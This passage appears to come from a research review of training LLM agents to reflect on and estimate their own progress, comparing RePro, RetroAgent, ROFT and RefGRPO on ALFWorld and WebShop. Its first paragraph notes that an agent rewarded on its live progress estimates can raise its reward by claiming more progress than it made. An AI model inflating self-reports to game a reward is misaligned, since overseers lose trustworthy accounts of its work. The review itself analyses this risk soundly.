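Ma and colleagues got inconsistent results when they used the agent's live estimates of its progress directly as rewards, without revising them in hindsight. The smallest model's average success rate on ALFWorld fell from 78.5% to 65.6%, while larger models improved on ALFWorld and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Rewarding live estimates is risky because the agent can increase its reward by claiming more progress. The outcome constrains a revised estimate, so RePro still depends on a success signal.

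Ma and colleagues also report that RePro's estimates separate successful attempts from failed ones much better than the baseline's. This comparison isn't fair, because the RePro estimates in it are the revised ones, which the agent wrote when it knew the outcome. The trained agent also still estimates its progress while it works, so the experiments don't show how well it would do without that step.

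### Taking the reflection away

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of removal in an interactive environment. After each training attempt, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. It earns extra reward if its progress estimate exceeds its best average success rate so far on that task. The lessons are stored, and the agent has access to stored lessons in only half of its training attempts, so it gets regular practice at working without them.

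In the stronger version, the agent also earns a reward for correctly predicting whether it succeeds. Without this reward, success on WebShop fell from 82.3% to 75.8%. But the prediction reward is multiplied by the task reward, so an agent that correctly predicts failure gets nothing if the task reward is zero. RefGRPO rewards correct predictions of both success and failure.

The table shows what happened on WebShop when the stored lessons were unavailable during testing. The figures are averages over three runs.

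| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7% |
| RetroAgent, no lessons during testing | 77.1% |
| RetroAgent, lessons during testing | 82.3% |

Most of what the reflections added on WebShop seems to depend on having the lessons available. RetroAgent also uses discounted returns, a different way of adding up rewards over an attempt, and that change alone raised GRPO to 74.7%. RetroAgent leads this version of GRPO by 7.6 points with lessons and 2.4 without them, and 2.4 points is within the variation between runs. The paper calls the drops without lessons minor and concludes that the weights have absorbed most of the feedback. About two-thirds of RetroAgent's lead over plain GRPO remains without lessons, but that lead includes the gain from discounted returns.

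ROFT and *Reflect, Retry, Reward* have better evidence that a gain lasts, because ROFT's agent never sees an explanation while doing a task and the models in *Reflect, Retry, Reward* improved on their first tries. Both tested mostly models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, on tasks where success can be checked exactly. RefGRPO's accuracy gain is also in the model's weights, but its self-assessments help only if the agent keeps making them and something acts on them, such as a program that passes doubtful answers to a person.
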